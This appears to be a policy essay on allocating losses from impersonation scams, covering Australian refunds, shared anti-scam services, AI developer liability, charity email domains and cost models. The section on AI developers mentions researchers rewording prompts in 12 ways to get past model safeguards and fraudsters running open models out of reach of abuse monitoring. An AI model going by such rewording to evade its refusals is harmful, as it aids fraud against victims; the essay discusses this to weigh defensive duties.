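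Gilbert + Tobin object more narrowly to Australia's proposed automatic refund for losses under A$3,000. They argue that because the refund has no exception for gross negligence, it could become a "honeypot" that attracts large numbers of small scams. The government could add a standard of caution like Britain's, but probably only for repeat claims, because assessing every small claim would defeat the purpose of an automatic refund.

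The American Bankers Association told Congress in 2024 that acting on only one step of a scam won't stop the surge in scams. That is a good reason to add duties at the other steps, but a poor reason to leave the loss with the victim until everyone else has agreed to act.

### Publicly funded shared services

No single company sees a whole fraud, so somebody has to combine the information each one holds. Australia set up a National Anti-Scam Centre to do this, and the government credits the centre with a 13.1% fall in reported losses between 2022 and 2023. Bagdoyan's testimony presents the centre as an example for the United States.

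Losses fell from a peak of A$3.1 billion in 2022 to about A$2 billion in 2024. *BVI* (2026), a paper on verifying callers, reports that they then rose by 7.8% to A$2.18 billion in 2025. The centre may have helped throughout, but these totals don't show how much of the change was due to its work, the banks' work or changes in the scams.

Taxpayers may object that they are paying to clean up channels that private companies profit from. A levy on phone companies, platforms and payment firms would address that objection and protect the service from budget cuts. An official contact register and a helpline are also useful whatever fraudsters do with AI, because neither depends on recognising a fake.

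### What AI developers can prevent

Consumer groups want developers to share the liability. In 2024 the FTC proposed extending its impersonation rule to companies that provide the "means and instrumentalities" of a fraud. The National Consumers League's *NCL supports AI liability rule, recommends extending its reach* backed liability for developers who know, or have reason to know, that their AI is helping fraudsters. Route Fifty's *FTC cracks down on AI impersonation scammers* (2024) reports that some technology trade associations were wary of being held liable for other people's acts without more clarity.

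The answer depends largely on what "reason to know" means. A developer has two main ways of finding out.

Refusals are based on one request at a time, so they can't easily separate a fraudster from a clinic's own web designer. Ji and colleagues also had 12 ways of rewording their prompts to get past safeguards. A stricter filter would turn away more designers but few determined fraudsters.

Abuse monitoring tracks an account's activity over time. A designer might build pages for three clinics in a month, but probably not for a thousand. A developer that ignores an account building pages for a thousand clinics has reason to know that it may be impersonating them.

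A fraudster can spread the work over several accounts. If he uses 50 accounts with 20 pages each, and a verified account costs $50 on the black market, the accounts add $2,500, or about 8%, to the earlier budget of about $32,000 for 1,000 fake institutions. That increase would be useful if he had no alternative.

A fraudster can avoid commercial services by running an open model on his own machine, where its developer can't monitor him. One open model, Llama 4, was among the few that beat criminals' kits in the earlier tests. A duty on commercial services can't raise his costs by more than the cost of switching to such a model, which is close to nothing for a simple payment page. To impersonate a famous bank, he doesn't need a model at all, because ordinary phishing kits are enough.

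The Consumer Federation of America (2024) proposed closing part of this gap by extending liability to companies that give scammers access to AI tools, even if the companies didn't build those tools. This would cover firms that run open models for paying customers, and many fraudsters would rather rent such a service than run their own machines. The proposal wouldn't affect fraudsters who do run their own.

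In *AI Generated Deepfake Financial Scams*, Lui and Miglionico propose requiring developers and social media platforms to obtain a licence before releasing software, and sharing liability among everyone involved in producing and spreading a deepfake. But licensing can't remove models that people have already downloaded, and it would burden small developers most.

Duties look more useful for voice cloning. Biometric Update reports that Senator Maggie Hassan has been pressing voice-cloning companies over scams. A company could make customers prove that the person whose voice they want to copy has agreed, for example by having that person read out a random sentence. This would help protect a mayor or a charity's patron as long as commercial clones are better than free ones. It would not stop a scammer from posing as a billing clerk, since a stock voice is good enough for that.

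Developers could also help others detect fakes. Ji and colleagues found that AI-made pages copied the look of buttons faithfully but often left out the fonts and line spacing of forms. Browser makers and hosting companies could look for these patterns, at least until the models improve.

There is a good case for giving developers a narrow duty to monitor accounts, keep records for investigators, close accounts that clone institutions in bulk, and share what those accounts reveal. Making developers refund victims is much harder to justify, because usually nobody can tell which model made a fake page, and the companies that could be sued would often not be the ones whose models the fraudster used.

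### The village charity

A charity might run a village hall on 8,000 a year, with two volunteers sending its appeals from a free email account. It has no domain of its own, so it can't set a DMARC record. A fraudster can open a similar account with the same provider, and his mail will pass every authentication check.

It can't meet a national hospital's standard, and there are three ways to deal with that.

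Exempting a small charity costs nothing to administer, and the charity would presumably ask for it, but exemptions also show fraudsters the easiest targets. The harm is at least limited to the charity's own donors. Exempting a small intermediary is riskier, because a fraudster can use it to reach anyone. Australia's draft rules would cover only platforms with at least 200,000 monthly Australian users and A$1 billion in Australian revenue, so fraudsters could move to the many platforms below those thresholds.

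Subsidies let each charity choose its own supplier. But its volunteers still have to manage the supplier, and the work starts again when a volunteer retires.

**A shared domain** moves the work to a county council or charity regulator, which could run charities.example and give the hall an address at villagehall.charities.example, with donation pages and email already set up.

Suppose a subsidy costs 300 a year per charity, while a shared service costs 100,000 a year plus 20 per charity:

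| Charities | Subsidies | Shared service |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30,000 | 102,000 |
| 357 | 107,100 | 107,140 |
| 1,000 | 300,000 | 120,000 |

On these assumptions a single district should pay subsidies, and a large county or a country should run a shared service.

A shared domain brings its own risks. The service must use strict alignment in DMARC, or one charity's mail could pass as another's. One stolen administrator login could also expose every member at once, as happened at Mobile Commons. Whoever runs the service also decides who gets in, and a new flood relief fund needs provisional entry within a day, perhaps vouched for by a council or an established charity.

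A shared sender name for texts is simpler because donors learn only one name. But it shows only that the sender is some approved charity, so one dishonest member could pose as another. To prevent this, the service should automatically put the charity's name at the start of each text instead of letting members type it.

Whichever of these a government chooses, it can still ask the smallest charities to use one address, list it in the charity register and never ask donors to pay into a new account. A charity that runs a village hall could do this in an evening.

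### Dividing 100 million

Suppose fake institutions take 80 million a year from victims in some country, and people spend time worth 20 million checking messages. The total is 100 million. Compare three rules:

- **Victims pay.** Nothing changes.
- **Refunds.** Payment firms refund 65% of losses and spend 12 million a year on prevention and claims. Both figures are close to Britain's experience, relative to losses.
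- **Duties.** Institutions spend 6 million on authentication, intermediaries spend 8 million on blocking fakes, and taxpayers spend 4 million on a register and helpline. Nobody refunds victims. These amounts are assumptions.

If refunds and duties each prevent 20% of losses, the bill looks like this, in millions:

| Who pays | Victims pay | Refunds | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims, after any refund | 80 | 22 | 64 |
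| Everyone, in checking time | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Payment firms | 0 | 54 | 0 |
| Institutions | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Intermediaries | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Taxpayers | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **Total** | **100** | **96** | **102** |

Refunds don't by themselves change the total loss from fraud. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Fighting authorised push payment fraud* (2023), the official forecast for the British refund rule, treats them as a transfer from firms to victims. They save money overall only if they lead firms to prevent more in fraud losses than the firms spend on prevention.

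The ranking depends on the prevention rates. This table shows the rule with the lowest total:

| | Duties prevent 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Refunds prevent 10%** | Victims pay | Victims pay | Duties | Duties |
| **Refunds prevent 20%** | Refunds | Refunds | Duties | Duties |
| **Refunds prevent 30%** | Refunds | Refunds | Refunds | Duties |

Refunds are worth their cost if they prevent more than 15% of losses, and duties are worth theirs if they prevent more than 22.5%. Duties are the better choice only if they prevent at least 7.5 percentage points more of the losses than refunds do.

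"Victims pay" has the lowest total in two cells, but it leaves 80 million with people who may each have lost their savings. An official could reasonably accept a total of 104 million to avoid that because, as Coleman argues, the cheapest rule may not be the fairest.

The time people spend on checks matters as much as fraud. If the register and helpline halved that time, the total under duties would fall by 10 million. At a 20% prevention rate, the total would then be 92 million under duties and 96 million under refunds.

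A government can also combine duties and refunds. If duties stop 30% of losses and refunds lead banks to stop 20% of the rest, the total is about 95 million, nearly the same as for duties alone, but victims bear 16 million instead of 56 million. If the banks stop only fakes that the phone companies would have stopped anyway, the total rises to 106 million, more than if the government did nothing. Before adding a second duty, a regulator should therefore count how many frauds in a recent sample the existing duty would have missed.
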